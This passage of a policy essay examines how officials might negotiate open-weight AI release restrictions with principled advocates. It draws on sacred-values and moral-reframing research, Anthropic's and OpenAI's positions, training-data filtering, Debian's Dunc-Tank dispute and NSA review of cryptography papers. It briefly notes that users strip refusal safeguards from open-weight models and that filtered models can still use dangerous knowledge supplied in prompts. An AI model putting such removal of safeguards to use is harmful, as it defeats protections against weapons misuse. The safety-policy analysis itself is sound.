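The opposite is true when a few determined people can do a lot of damage. In earlier work, Ryan found that moral conviction contributes to people's eagerness to take part in politics, so absolutists may campaign harder than other opponents. If each absolutist counts for three other advocates, the threshold in the third row of the table falls from 23% to 9%. A voluntary agreement to delay release is even more fragile. If ten developers have equally capable models and one publishes its model out of anger, the other nine can no longer keep that capability from spreading.

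Negotiators also have to consider how everyone else who hears about the offer will react. A government could pay a company that releases its weights for purely commercial reasons and still anger the volunteers who improve the company's models. Secrecy would limit the reaction only until someone reported the deal, and the volunteers might then resent the secrecy too.

### Offers and concessions over open weights

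In the dispute over open weights, material offers are easier to identify than symbolic concessions. The table sorts some things the other side could offer an advocate in return for a six-month delay.

| Offer | What the advocate gains | What the other side gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A government contract or free computing time | Money or its equivalent | Money |
| Protection from lawsuits over misuse of her model | Lower legal risk | A way to hold her responsible |
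| A closed company retracts a claim that only a few companies can be trusted with powerful models | Nothing practical | A moral claim to control the technology |
| The government declares that publishing weights is a freedom that it may limit only in exceptional cases | Nothing practical, unless the law changes | A general claim to authority over release |
| A closed company publishes the weights of one of its own models | A model that she can use | Commercial advantage, and perhaps a claim that secrecy is necessary |

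The first two are material offers and could backfire with an absolutist. Both can be good policy for other reasons. Signatories of the July letter asked for public computing power, and the government could provide it to everyone without asking anyone to withhold anything in return.

The company's retraction and the government's declaration come closest to the symbolic concessions in the field experiments. The declaration resembles Israel's concession in the refugees' second deal, which recognized the right of return in principle without letting anyone return. Advocates might welcome the declaration, or they might see it as an empty phrase in a law that restricts them.

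Ginges and colleagues expected symbolic concessions to work because both sides would then have lost something they held sacred. A gesture may therefore not help if the government gives up nothing by making it. Officials who never claimed a general power over release, for example, lose nothing by renouncing it. Similarly, a company that believed in closed models only because they were profitable has no protected value to surrender.

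Supporters of restriction who do have a protected value, such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon, can't give it up as a symbolic concession, because allowing people to publish models that could help build one would be more dangerous in practice. They may be able to retract a related claim, such as that people who publish weights don't care about safety. Apologizing for that accusation would leave every proposed safeguard in place, but the apology would have to be sincere, and some supporters of restriction may still believe the accusation.

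### OpenAI's change of position

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to making a symbolic concession in January 2025. Asked about releasing weights during a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, he said he personally thought that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy wasn't its highest priority. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models under a permissive licence, which were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

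Altman's remark resembles the apologies in the field experiments because he admitted a fault and gave advocates nothing practical. But he spoke for himself and asked for nothing in return. Absolutist students in the survey learned of Israel's apology as part of a deal that required Palestinians to give something up. Altman's listeners had no deal to judge, so their reaction could not show whether the remark made a compromise easier to accept.

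Advocates also had reason to doubt that Altman's concession required him to give up a protected value. Less than two weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, an open-weight model that competed with OpenAI's own. An advocate could conclude that Altman had changed his mind about the market. Signing the July 2026 letter may not have removed doubts about sincerity either, because OpenAI was reportedly lobbying privately for limits on Chinese open models.

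The release of gpt-oss was a bigger sacrifice than the remark, but it also gave people two useful models. If advocates spoke more kindly of OpenAI afterwards, they may simply have liked the models. OpenAI kept the training data private, so the release did not meet the Free Software Foundation's conditions for a free application.

Nobody seems to have surveyed principled advocates before and after either event to see whether their attitudes changed. The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative did not obviously soften their published demands in 2026, but this is weak evidence that the gestures failed, because OpenAI had not asked either organisation to accept a restriction.

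Researchers could test a symbolic concession properly by showing advocates one of three versions of a proposal for a six-month delay. One group would read the basic proposal, another would read it with an offer of free computing time, and the third would read it with a public admission by closed developers that they had been wrong to claim sole responsibility for powerful AI. Everyone would first answer the question that identifies absolutists.

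This would take a larger survey than one that only estimates the share of absolutists. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers need about 64 absolutists for each of the three versions, or 192 in total. If a fifth of principled advocates are absolutists, researchers would have to survey about 960 advocates to find that many.

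## Arguments and terms that fit the advocates' own values

An apology or a retracted claim doesn't change the terms of a proposal. Supporters of a release restriction can also change their argument for it, or change the restriction itself. If an official wants the head of the small laboratory to hold back her model for six months, he could argue that the delay will protect the freedom of the people who later use the model. He could instead replace the delay with a sixty-day test that her closed rivals must also pass. She has reason to be suspicious of a new argument, because he gives up almost nothing by making it. Changing the terms requires him to give something up, and she can read the new terms before she agrees. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on open-weights advocates in an experiment, though psychologists have often tested new arguments on other people.

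### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from the audience's moral values instead of one's own. It gives people a reason they may not have considered, whereas the framing that students resisted in Tanner and Medin's study only described the same outcomes in new words.

People rarely appeal to the other side's values unprompted. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked 93 liberal Americans to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance of a $50 bonus if it worked. Most (74%) appealed to fairness or protection from harm, which liberals tend to stress more than conservatives do. Only 9% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, which conservatives tend to stress more, and 34% contradicted one of those values. When 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the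 official language, 70% argued from their own side's values and 8% from the other side's.

Feinberg and Willer then ran four experiments to test whether reframed arguments are more persuasive. The table shows how much more the side that usually opposes the position supported it after the reframed argument, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Position | Reframed argument | Compared with | Audience | Difference in support (95% interval) |
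|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Uninsured people spread disease | Health care is a right | Conservatives | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| High military spending | The military helps poor people get ahead | The military unites the nation | Liberals | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex couples are patriotic | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Conservatives | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
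| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex couples are patriotic | An article about skiing | Conservatives | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| English as the official language | Immigrants would face less discrimination | An article about neckties | Liberals | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

Half a point out of five is a respectable effect for one short article, but several of the intervals come close to zero. The "conservatives" were also only slightly conservative. Their figures are estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of each sample's average, and because the samples leaned left, that person scored between 4.7 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale where 4 means moderate. The liberals in the table scored about 1.9, so the evidence about people with firm views comes from them. Participants did not report whether they held a protected value.

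Later results are mixed. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* argues that the design of the earlier experiments could not show whether conservatives also respond to arguments from care and fairness. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports two studies of the 2016 presidential election. In the second, the predicted interaction was not significant for two of the three measures. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, arguments from care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a candidate who favoured refugees, but did not change their views on refugee policy or their behaviour.

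*Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, reports the clearest null result. Climate messages that matched a reader's moral values won no more support for climate policy than other messages, and readers thought mismatched messages were less effective. An official who guesses wrong about an advocate's values could therefore do worse than one who doesn't guess.

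Pooled results suggest that fitting a message to its audience makes it somewhat more persuasive. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) combined 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, needs or values, and found an average correlation of 0.20 between matching and persuasion. Few of those experiments resemble an attempt to change a committed opponent's mind. Meta-analyses of moral appeals, such as reminders to behave honestly or generously, also find small benefits. Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues found an average benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation across more than 400 studies, although the appeals backfired significantly in 12% of them. According to the University of Groningen, a meta-analysis by Xu and co-authors found no condition in which moral appeals did harm on average. These findings are compatible, because appeals that help on average can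 still backfire in individual studies. Xu's team also found that assertive language weakened the appeals by threatening people's sense of autonomy, which could matter with advocates who object to other people controlling their computers.

### When a moral argument hardens the attitude

An argument can persuade someone and still make the next negotiation harder. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, using messages against police surveillance software and algorithms that help companies hire. These technologies are closer to open weights than same-sex marriage is, because few people have held views on them for long.

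In the first two studies, American participants read a neutral description of the technology and gave their opinion. A week later they read either the same description again or a version with arguments against the technology. In the moral versions, the argument was that the technology harmed people, violated their liberty or treated them unfairly. In the non-moral version, it was that the technology was expensive and inefficient. Participants then rated their support and how far their position rested on their beliefs about right and wrong. The third study did not include the first week's session. The table shows differences from the group that read only the neutral description, in standard deviations.

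| Study | Argument against the technology | Support | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1. Surveillance | Liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1. Surveillance | Cost | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2. Hiring (1,590 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2. Hiring | Cost | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring (1,015 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
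| 3. Hiring | Cost | −0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and practical arguments were about equally persuasive, but moral arguments made people see the matter more as one of right and wrong, while arguments about cost made them see it less that way. That decrease was not quite significant in the first study.

The third study also measured compromise. Participants played a game for real money against someone with the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same one. People who had read the moral argument offered their opponents less than the control group did, by 0.16 standard deviations. This effect is small. A random person from the moral argument group would be less generous than a random person from the control group about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the argument had no effect. People who had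 read the moral argument also gave more support to a politician who refused to compromise. Those who had read the argument about cost were neither measurably more nor less willing to compromise in the game than the control group.

In a part of their work that they call exploratory, Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that anger and disgust make an attitude more moral, and that thinking about expense makes it less so. Their participants were members of the public. Principled advocates already see openness as a moral matter, so their attitudes may have less room to harden. Engineers who like open weights for practical reasons have more room. If officials tell them that a delay honours the sacred freedom of users, some may come to believe that user freedom is sacred, and hold the officials to it when the next restriction comes.

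Talking only about costs and schedules may not be enough. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which practical arguments persuaded people whose attitudes had no moral basis but failed with those whose attitudes did. The head of the laboratory may feel as unheard by an official who talks only about efficiency as by one who offers her a contract. The safest course may be to make a moral argument only to people who already hold the value it appeals to, and to discuss practical matters in practical terms with everyone else, though no experiment has tested that combination.

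### Seven tactics and a speech in Bonn

In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod suggest seven tactics, based on their surveys, interviews with leaders in the Middle East and a wide range of historical cases. Several of the tactics change only what people say. Each side can renounce old claims that it knows to be false, show respect by using the other side's preferred name for itself, apologise for what it sincerely regrets, and stop blaming a group for things the group can't control. Supporters of restriction could, for example, stop holding American volunteers responsible for what Chinese laboratories do.

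Negotiators can also use a value's vagueness. In the Second World War, the United States had promised to accept only Japan's unconditional surrender, and Japan insisted on keeping its Emperor. The Americans let him keep his title and his liberty, and still called the surrender unconditional. This approach would be harder with the word "open". Although the word is vague, organisations such as the Open Source Initiative have spent years defining it, and they would notice if a law called a model open when nobody could download it.

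The remaining tactics change the terms by postponing a goal or temporarily ranking another above it. David Ben-Gurion accepted a partition of Palestine without control of Jerusalem to get a Jewish state, and considered the loss provisional. A developer could likewise agree to publish later without agreeing that publishing is optional. Atran and Axelrod add that Ben-Gurion later argued against settling the West Bank, which they take as a sign that a provisional ranking of values can become permanent. An advocate might read the same story as a warning that people who agree to postpone a goal may end up abandoning it.

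Atran and Axelrod's account of Germany and Israel shows how an acknowledgement can change what a payment means. Israel was a new state and badly needed money, but it would not ask Germany directly for compensation for the property of murdered Jews, because it found any official contact morally abhorrent. It insisted that Germany first publicly express contrition. The two sides negotiated the text, and on 27 September 1951 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told the parliament in Bonn that Germans were aware of the immeasurable suffering of the Jews. Adenauer also claimed that the overwhelming majority of Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part. Atran and Axelrod call the statement half-hearted, but it was enough to start a reconciliation that led to reparations.

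Israel's need for money may have mattered more than the speech, but one case is not enough to tell. The payment also compensated people for something Germany had taken from them, which is different from paying a developer to give something up. Atran and Axelrod chose their cases knowing how they had ended, so the cases don't show how often the tactics fail.

### "A public good" and the reply to it

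In a post of 27 July 2026, Anthropic tried to argue for restrictions in terms that defenders of open weights might accept. The company had become the most prominent holdout from the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and its critics said it wanted a ban to protect its business. In the post, chief executive Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

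Amodei instead asked the United States to keep powerful chips out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation, and he called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He agreed with the July letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he doubted that openness necessarily helps people build safeguards, or helps defenders more than attackers, and he wanted tests to settle such questions. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to put in place.

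Masnick (2026) replied two days later on the technology site Techdirt, in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. In the rest of the headline, he accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes those models good. He asked why a crackdown on distillation is also needed if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, and concluded that it would only hurt cheaper competitors. He also argued that mandatory tests could become an expensive box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. He considered the security argument old and wrong, because software flaws tend to get fixed faster when outsiders can inspect the software.

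The answer to Masnick's question about distillation lies in Amodei's main worry, which is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. A model that a laboratory trains in secret for an army would never undergo a release test, so a crackdown on distillation has a purpose that tests can't serve, whether or not it is good policy. The comparison with software is also weaker than Masnick suggests. When outsiders find a flaw in a program, users can install the repaired version, but if they find that a published model can help with a biological weapon, the people who want that help will keep the old copy.

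Masnick is more convincing about who would benefit. Action against distillation would slow laboratories that publish their weights, and Anthropic sells models that people would buy instead. Amodei's exemption for less capable models partly addresses the complaint about testing costs, but it would not help a small laboratory that built a very capable model.

Amodei conceded little. He calls these models a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. Stallman, who thinks "advantages" is too weak a word for free software, would find nothing there about a user's right to control a program. Amodei also limited his praise to models without dangerous capabilities, which hardly anyone had proposed restricting for safety reasons. The dispute is about models that do have such capabilities, and he did not say how much danger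 is too much or who should decide.

*Reframing Sacred Values* describes similar failures of recognition. In 2004 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, apologised to Iraqis whom guards had abused at Abu Ghraib prison, but then blamed the abuse on a few wayward soldiers. Many people in the Arab world dismissed the apology as insincere. After the Kashmir earthquake of 2005, villagers cited the helicopters and official signs that came with American aid as evidence that the United States was trying to buy their support. They praised Cuban doctors who came and left without making speeches. Atran and Axelrod conclude that people trust an initiative less the more self-interested it looks.

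Anthropic had this problem before Amodei wrote anything, because it had never released an open-weight model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including administration adviser David Sacks, had warned that the largest companies could use safety scrutiny to keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that style and posture mattered as much as policy in this quarrel, and that Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI to be confrontational. A reader who already has these suspicions can dismiss "public good" as a phrase meant to soften them up and skip to the list of demands.

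However, Masnick called safety testing important and accepted that there are legitimate reasons to require it. His objections were about cost, competition and motive, and terms can do something about all three. Public money could pay for the tests. Anthropic could campaign for testing and distillation rules separately, so that people could support one without the other. It could also publish the weights of an older model to show that it is willing to act on what it has said. We can't infer from this how an absolutist would respond, because Masnick argues mostly from competition and user control, and nobody has measured his values.

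### Which restriction respects which value

Advocates of open weights appeal to several values, and a restriction may damage one without affecting another. Four come up repeatedly: users' freedom to run and change a model, the spread of power among many developers, scrutiny by outsiders, and access for people who defend computer systems. The table shows how each of the five forms of restriction affects these values, based on what the restriction permits.

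| Restriction | User freedom | Dispersed power | Outside scrutiny | Access for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Lost | Lost | Only if the developer allows it | Only if the developer allows it |
| Test before release | Kept once the model passes | Kept if small developers can afford the test | Improved if testers publish their results | Late |
| Fixed delay | Kept after the delay | Reduced if closed developers need not wait | Late | Kept if defenders get the model early |
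| Use-limited licence | Lost | Reduced, since the developer sets the terms | Mostly kept | Kept unless the licence forbids security work |
| Access without download | Lost | Lost | On the developer's terms | On the developer's terms |

The use-limited licence seems a poor term to propose, because it breaks the rule that the Free Software Foundation defends most firmly and may not add much safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its open-weight models for military purposes anyway. A test with a fixed end date does better on both counts, because it restricts the developer only temporarily and doesn't restrict users once the model is released.

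Access without download may satisfy people who care mainly about defence, depending on what the service will do. After the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did the work instead, reviewing more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. A closed developer could switch off such refusals for defenders it had checked. But a company under attack would still need the developer's permission to investigate with its model, whereas it could run downloaded weights at once.

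Dispersed power is the hardest of the four to protect, because almost every restriction needs someone to enforce it. Supporters of open weights like that no single company can control who uses a model or how. A government agency that decides which models are safe would hold some of that power. Besides setting a deadline and holding closed models to the same rules, a law could limit the agency by naming the dangers it may test for and letting developers appeal to a court. An advocate who fears concentrated power would still give something up, but less than if officials could decide case by case.

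Özcan and her colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, propose tiered release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users, for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. Nothing would change at the lower tiers, so a student could still publish a small model as freely as she can now. At the top tier, a vaccine laboratory could study the weights directly, which is better for scrutiny and defence than a hosted service. However, this tier would not offer open weights in the ordinary sense, and one careless or dishonest user could make the weights public permanently.

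Their case for tiers contains a bad and a good example of arguing from the advocates' values. In the report they write that openness should rest on demonstrated safety, "not ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". Someone who believes that users have a right to control their software will take "ideology" to mean her own principle, and is unlikely to read the rest sympathetically. In the later article they warn that a single serious misuse could end openness altogether. That argument asks advocates to give up some openness now to keep more of it later. It may be more persuasive, since most of the exceptions that Baron and Leshner's students thought of had this form. But it depends on a prediction about how the public would react to a disaster, which an advocate may reasonably doubt.

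### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

For some dangers, a developer may be able to publish a model's weights without releasing the dangerous knowledge. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that safeguard because the knowledge is still in the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that after OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of versions without its safeguards appeared. With data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents before training begins, so the model never learns what they contain.

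In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons and trained the models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, outperforming earlier safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

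But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information they lacked when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model might infer more of what the developer left out. Attackers with more data or money than the researchers could train for longer. The method would probably help less against cyberattacks, because the knowledge an attacker needs overlaps with ordinary programming.

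Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, is a practical example. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, and then published the weights, code and training data. In his post, Amodei mentions another possibility, research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in separate modules. Critics say that technical safeguards either weaken useful abilities or fail against determined users. Özcan and colleagues are cautious about technical safeguards in general for this reason, but they think it is too early to give up on them.

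Filtering the training data breaks none of Stallman's rules for free software, and no agency has to approve each user. Outsiders can examine the weights as closely as before. Filtering mostly disadvantages defenders, because a model without knowledge of dangerous viruses is less useful to people developing vaccines. They could add the missing knowledge to their own copy and keep that copy private.

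One remaining conflict is over training data, which the Free Software Foundation wants developers to share. Publishing the filtered data would be harmless, but a list of the removed documents would show anyone who wanted to make a weapon what to read. A developer could describe the filter in general terms and let a few trusted outsiders check the list. The Open Source Initiative, which accepts a detailed description of the data in place of the data itself, might find this more acceptable than the foundation would.

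### Honest and dishonest reframing

Someone could object that this is manipulation. The official wants the model withheld, doesn't much care about user freedom, and talks about it because a psychologist told him it works. Feinberg and Willer's health-care experiment illustrates the objection. The argument that moved conservatives described uninsured Americans as unclean, infected and diseased. People who support universal health care out of compassion might well be ashamed to use it. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals and conservatives to choose between arguments for their own side, majorities of both recognized that the reframed one would persuade opponents better, but 20% of those liberals and 6% of those conservatives said they would not send it.

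People can honestly argue from a value they don't share. The claim "If you care about dispersed power, this rule leaves more of it than that one" is true or false regardless of what the speaker cares about. In the experiment on military spending, the reframed argument seems to have worked by convincing liberals that the military reduces inequality. Its honesty depends on whether the military does reduce inequality, and research on persuasion can't establish that.

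The same check applies when the official tells the head of the laboratory that a sixty-day test will protect small developers from large companies. If public money pays for the test and closed companies face the same wait, he may well be right. If the test costs $5 million and only open models need it, he is wrong, and more persuasive wording makes the deception worse. The check also applies to redescribing a taboo trade-off as a tragic one.

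A negotiator can mislead an advocate with true statements if he leaves out his own reasons. If he fears biological weapons but talks only about small developers, she may agree to the test and later learn that he expects to restrict her next model regardless of how the rule affects competition. He should tell her what worries him as well as why the rule might suit her. Amodei did this when he described his fears about authoritarian governments and viruses, which gave Masnick something specific to argue with.

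The official must also accept the value when it works against him. If he defends the test as outside scrutiny, he should agree to publish the results for closed models too, including embarrassing ones. If the testers find nothing dangerous in the advocate's model, he should let her release it on the sixty-first day.

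## How open software and research communities responded to money and to limits

Survey participants respond to hypothetical offers, but some communities close to the open-weights advocates have had to respond to real ones. In 2006, volunteer programmers saw a fund pay two of their colleagues for work that everyone else did for nothing. Cryptographers, security researchers and virologists have faced requests to hold back work that they would normally have published at once. None of these people were deciding about model weights, but unlike most participants in the experiments, they had careers and principles at stake.

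### The plan to pay Debian's release managers

Debian, the volunteer project that builds a free operating system, had nearly a thousand developers in 2006 and often missed its release dates. That September, several senior members set up a separate body called Dunc-Tank to collect donations. They wanted to pay the two release managers, Steve Langasek and Andreas Barth, $6,000 each to work full-time for a month. According to LWN's *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org*, the aim was to release the next version, codenamed etch, on schedule on 4 December.

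Dunc-Tank paid two people to do more of the free software work they already did, without asking anyone to give up a principle. But Anthony Towns, the elected project leader, ran it with his deputy, so many developers did not believe it was really separate from Debian. Hertzog (2006), a member of its board, described it as an imperfect trial that would show whether it was worth developing "something more acceptable to everybody".

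On 20 September a developer proposed recalling Towns. Debian's *General Resolution* (2006) lists eight seconders, including Towns himself. In *Re: Proposal: Recall the Project Leader* (2006), one supporter of the motion explained that he objected to the leader's part in the plan, not the plan itself. The recall failed by 277 votes to 48, according to LWN's *Results for General Resolution* (2006). The developers passed a second resolution stating that Debian did not object to the experiment but had not decided on it.

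The votes did not end the protest. On 26 October, Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues (2006), in *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"*, claimed that the plan had already done more harm than any good it could ever do. The 17 signatories said that people had resigned, abandoned packages or cut back on security work, and that the project's weekly newsletter no longer came out every week. They admitted that such things sometimes happen anyway, but blamed Dunc-Tank for all of them. Other opponents started Dunc-Bank, a mock experiment to see how far aggressive bug reporting could delay the release.

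Debian released etch on 8 April 2007, four months late. Opponents had called the experiment a failure as soon as the release missed its December date. Byfield, in *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash*, reports that Barth's view was more mixed. Barth said that with pay he could fix a couple of bugs a day, whereas a single bug had taken him several days of spare time. But he also said that some people who used to do good work had "reduced their involvement drastically" before he started. Towns agreed in *Re: Debian Etch Stable* (2006) that some developers were contributing less, which he attributed to deliberate protest or loss of interest, but he added that other critics were still working hard on the release.

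The protest may not have caused the delay. In a February 2007 talk, *Debian etch*, the developer Martin Krafft listed more than a hundred serious bugs, an unrealistic release date and a kernel (the core of the operating system) that was not ready. He credited the paid managers with a sharp fall in the number of serious bugs, and thought that Dunc-Bank's bug reports had improved quality too. But he could not separate either effect from other factors, and nobody can now, because there is no comparable release without the payments.

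### What the protesters minded

Most of the protesters' stated reasons were about unequal treatment. Companies had paid people to work on Debian for years, and Jaspert and his co-signatories wrote that they had no problem with that, "quite the opposite". They complained of a "two-class project", in which the fund paid the two people who had set the deadline while others did much of the work unpaid. They also objected to the size of the payments, the timing, and the lack of any way to measure success.

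In Fiske and Tetlock's terms, this is mainly a complaint about equality matching. If the protesters had considered any payment for Debian work taboo, company salaries should have offended them too. But people may give the reasons they expect to persuade others. Parsons (2006), another developer, said that a minority of opponents thought paying for developers' time was always a bad idea. An opponent who signed himself Sam (2006) called this a straw man of his own views. Both may have been right, since Sam could speak only for himself.

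Unlike the Swiss villagers, the developers who reportedly withdrew their work were reacting to payments to other people. If a government paid a laboratory to delay a model, the laboratory's unpaid contributors could react the same way.

Debian's developers later answered more systematically in a 2022 survey. *Analysis of the Debian Developer Survey (2022)* (Gupta and Sánchez, 2023) reports that 62% of 224 respondents would be fine with Debian paying contributors, 29% were uncertain and 9% disagreed. Only 4% said that Debian should never pay for any work, and 9% said that outside funders never should. The survey also asked which conditions would make respondents happy with such payments.

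| Condition | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The work happens in the open and anyone in Debian can contribute | 88% |
| The work complies with Debian's free software guidelines | 86% |
| A volunteer always reviews the work | 53% |
| I have a fair chance to apply for similar funding | 47% |
| No team consists only of paid contributors | 44% |
| Paid contributors do not outnumber volunteers in a team | 29% |

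Openness was the most common condition and mattered to nearly all of the developers, while fair access to the money mattered to about half. A payment to keep model weights private would violate the openness condition, so developers who welcome payment for open work may still reject such an offer.

The survey probably overstates the support for payment. Only 22% of eligible developers completed it, and its sponsor, Freexian, is a company that pays Debian developers. It also missed anyone who had left over Dunc-Tank and never come back. Support was lower among daily contributors (55%) than among those who contributed monthly or less (67%). Debian's practice did not change quickly despite the majority in favour. In a comment on *The things nobody wants to pay for* (2024), Hertzog wrote that Debian still did not spend donations on developers' time, although Freexian paid for it from outside.

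### Whether payment reduces unpaid work

Research on open-source projects in general gives a better idea of how money affects the people who receive it. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, pooled 41 studies of people who contribute to open-source software and similar projects. Across ten samples, monetary rewards had a correlation of 0.25 with the amount of work people did. The correlation was 0.34 for actual payment and 0.17 for expecting or wanting money. People who were paid or who valued money also tended to enjoy the work slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21, whereas they should have enjoyed it less if money displaced enjoyment.

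These correlations compare different people at one time. If companies hire the volunteers who already enjoy the work most, paid developers will report more enjoyment even if the salary has reduced it. Omidmand and Nosratabadi acknowledge this and recommend following the same contributors before and after their pay begins. They also left out ideology, because few studies had measured it and those that had used different definitions. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the contributors who most resemble principled advocates.

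In May 2019, GitHub started a programme that let people sponsor individual developers. Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, compared developers who signed up with a random group who did not, before and after the launch. After adjusting for the earlier difference between the groups, those who signed up created 54% more new projects than the others. Some of this increase may reflect who joined, since a developer planning a busy year has more reason to ask for sponsors.

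After receiving a first sponsorship, however, developers started 16% fewer new projects than those who had signed up but had no sponsor. They also opened fewer issues, the public reports of problems that help people work together on code, but changed their code about as often as before. The decline did not get worse when GitHub stopped matching donations, so disappointment with small sums probably does not explain it.

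Conti and colleagues suggest that payment crowded out the wish to create things for the community. Sponsors may also prefer developers to maintain the software they already use. Medappa, Tunc and Li found that sponsorship increased maintenance but crowded out creative work among contributors who were more involved in the community. That pattern should concern anyone planning to pay committed advocates, although the developers in these studies had agreed to accept money, which excludes absolutists who would refuse it.

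All of these programmes paid people only to produce open software, so they cannot show whether paying people to keep it closed would backfire in the way Ginges and colleagues found among absolutists.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Open-source organisations have been much firmer about limits on use than about money. Debian adopted its free software guidelines in 1997, and the Open Source Initiative based its Open Source Definition on them the following year. Both documents prohibit licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of endeavour, and give business and genetic research as examples of such fields.

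Programmers have tested the rule against restricting how open software is used by adding limits that hardly anyone would oppose in principle. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, released code on the condition that it "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Debian treats software under that licence as non-free. Crockford liked to tell audiences that IBM's lawyers had asked for an exemption and that he had given the company permission to do evil. In 2019 Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. The Open Source Initiative said the licence was not open source and asked her to remove wording that might suggest otherwise.

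The Open Source Initiative gives mostly practical reasons for a rule that has no exceptions. In its notes on the Open Source Definition, it says that open source benefits from the widest range of contributors and that it wants commercial users to join in. It lets a licence remind people of export laws but not include those laws as conditions. In its published answers to common questions, it says more bluntly that giving everyone freedom means giving it to evil people too. It is hard to tell whether the rule is a protected value, since an organisation can defend an absolute rule because it expects exceptions to cause more trouble than they prevent.

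Debian is more flexible about what it distributes than about what it calls free. It has long kept a separate archive for software that fails its guidelines. In October 2022 its developers voted to include non-free firmware, which many computers need to work, in the official installer. They changed the project's founding document to permit this but did not reclassify the firmware as free. Debian might treat a model with a use-limited licence similarly, making it available to users but not calling it free software. Debian's developers could accept that without agreeing that the limits are legitimate.

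### Review of cryptography papers

Governments kept most advanced research on codes secret until university researchers began to publish their own in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, feared that these papers would help other countries protect their messages. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. He could have gone to prison for discussing it. After protests from his university and the press, the government withdrew the order within a few months.

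The NSA then tried negotiation. At its request, the American Council on Education brought together mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 this Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a voluntary trial in which researchers would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency would quickly ask for any changes and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser from National Academy of Sciences nominees. The author could still publish against the committee's advice.

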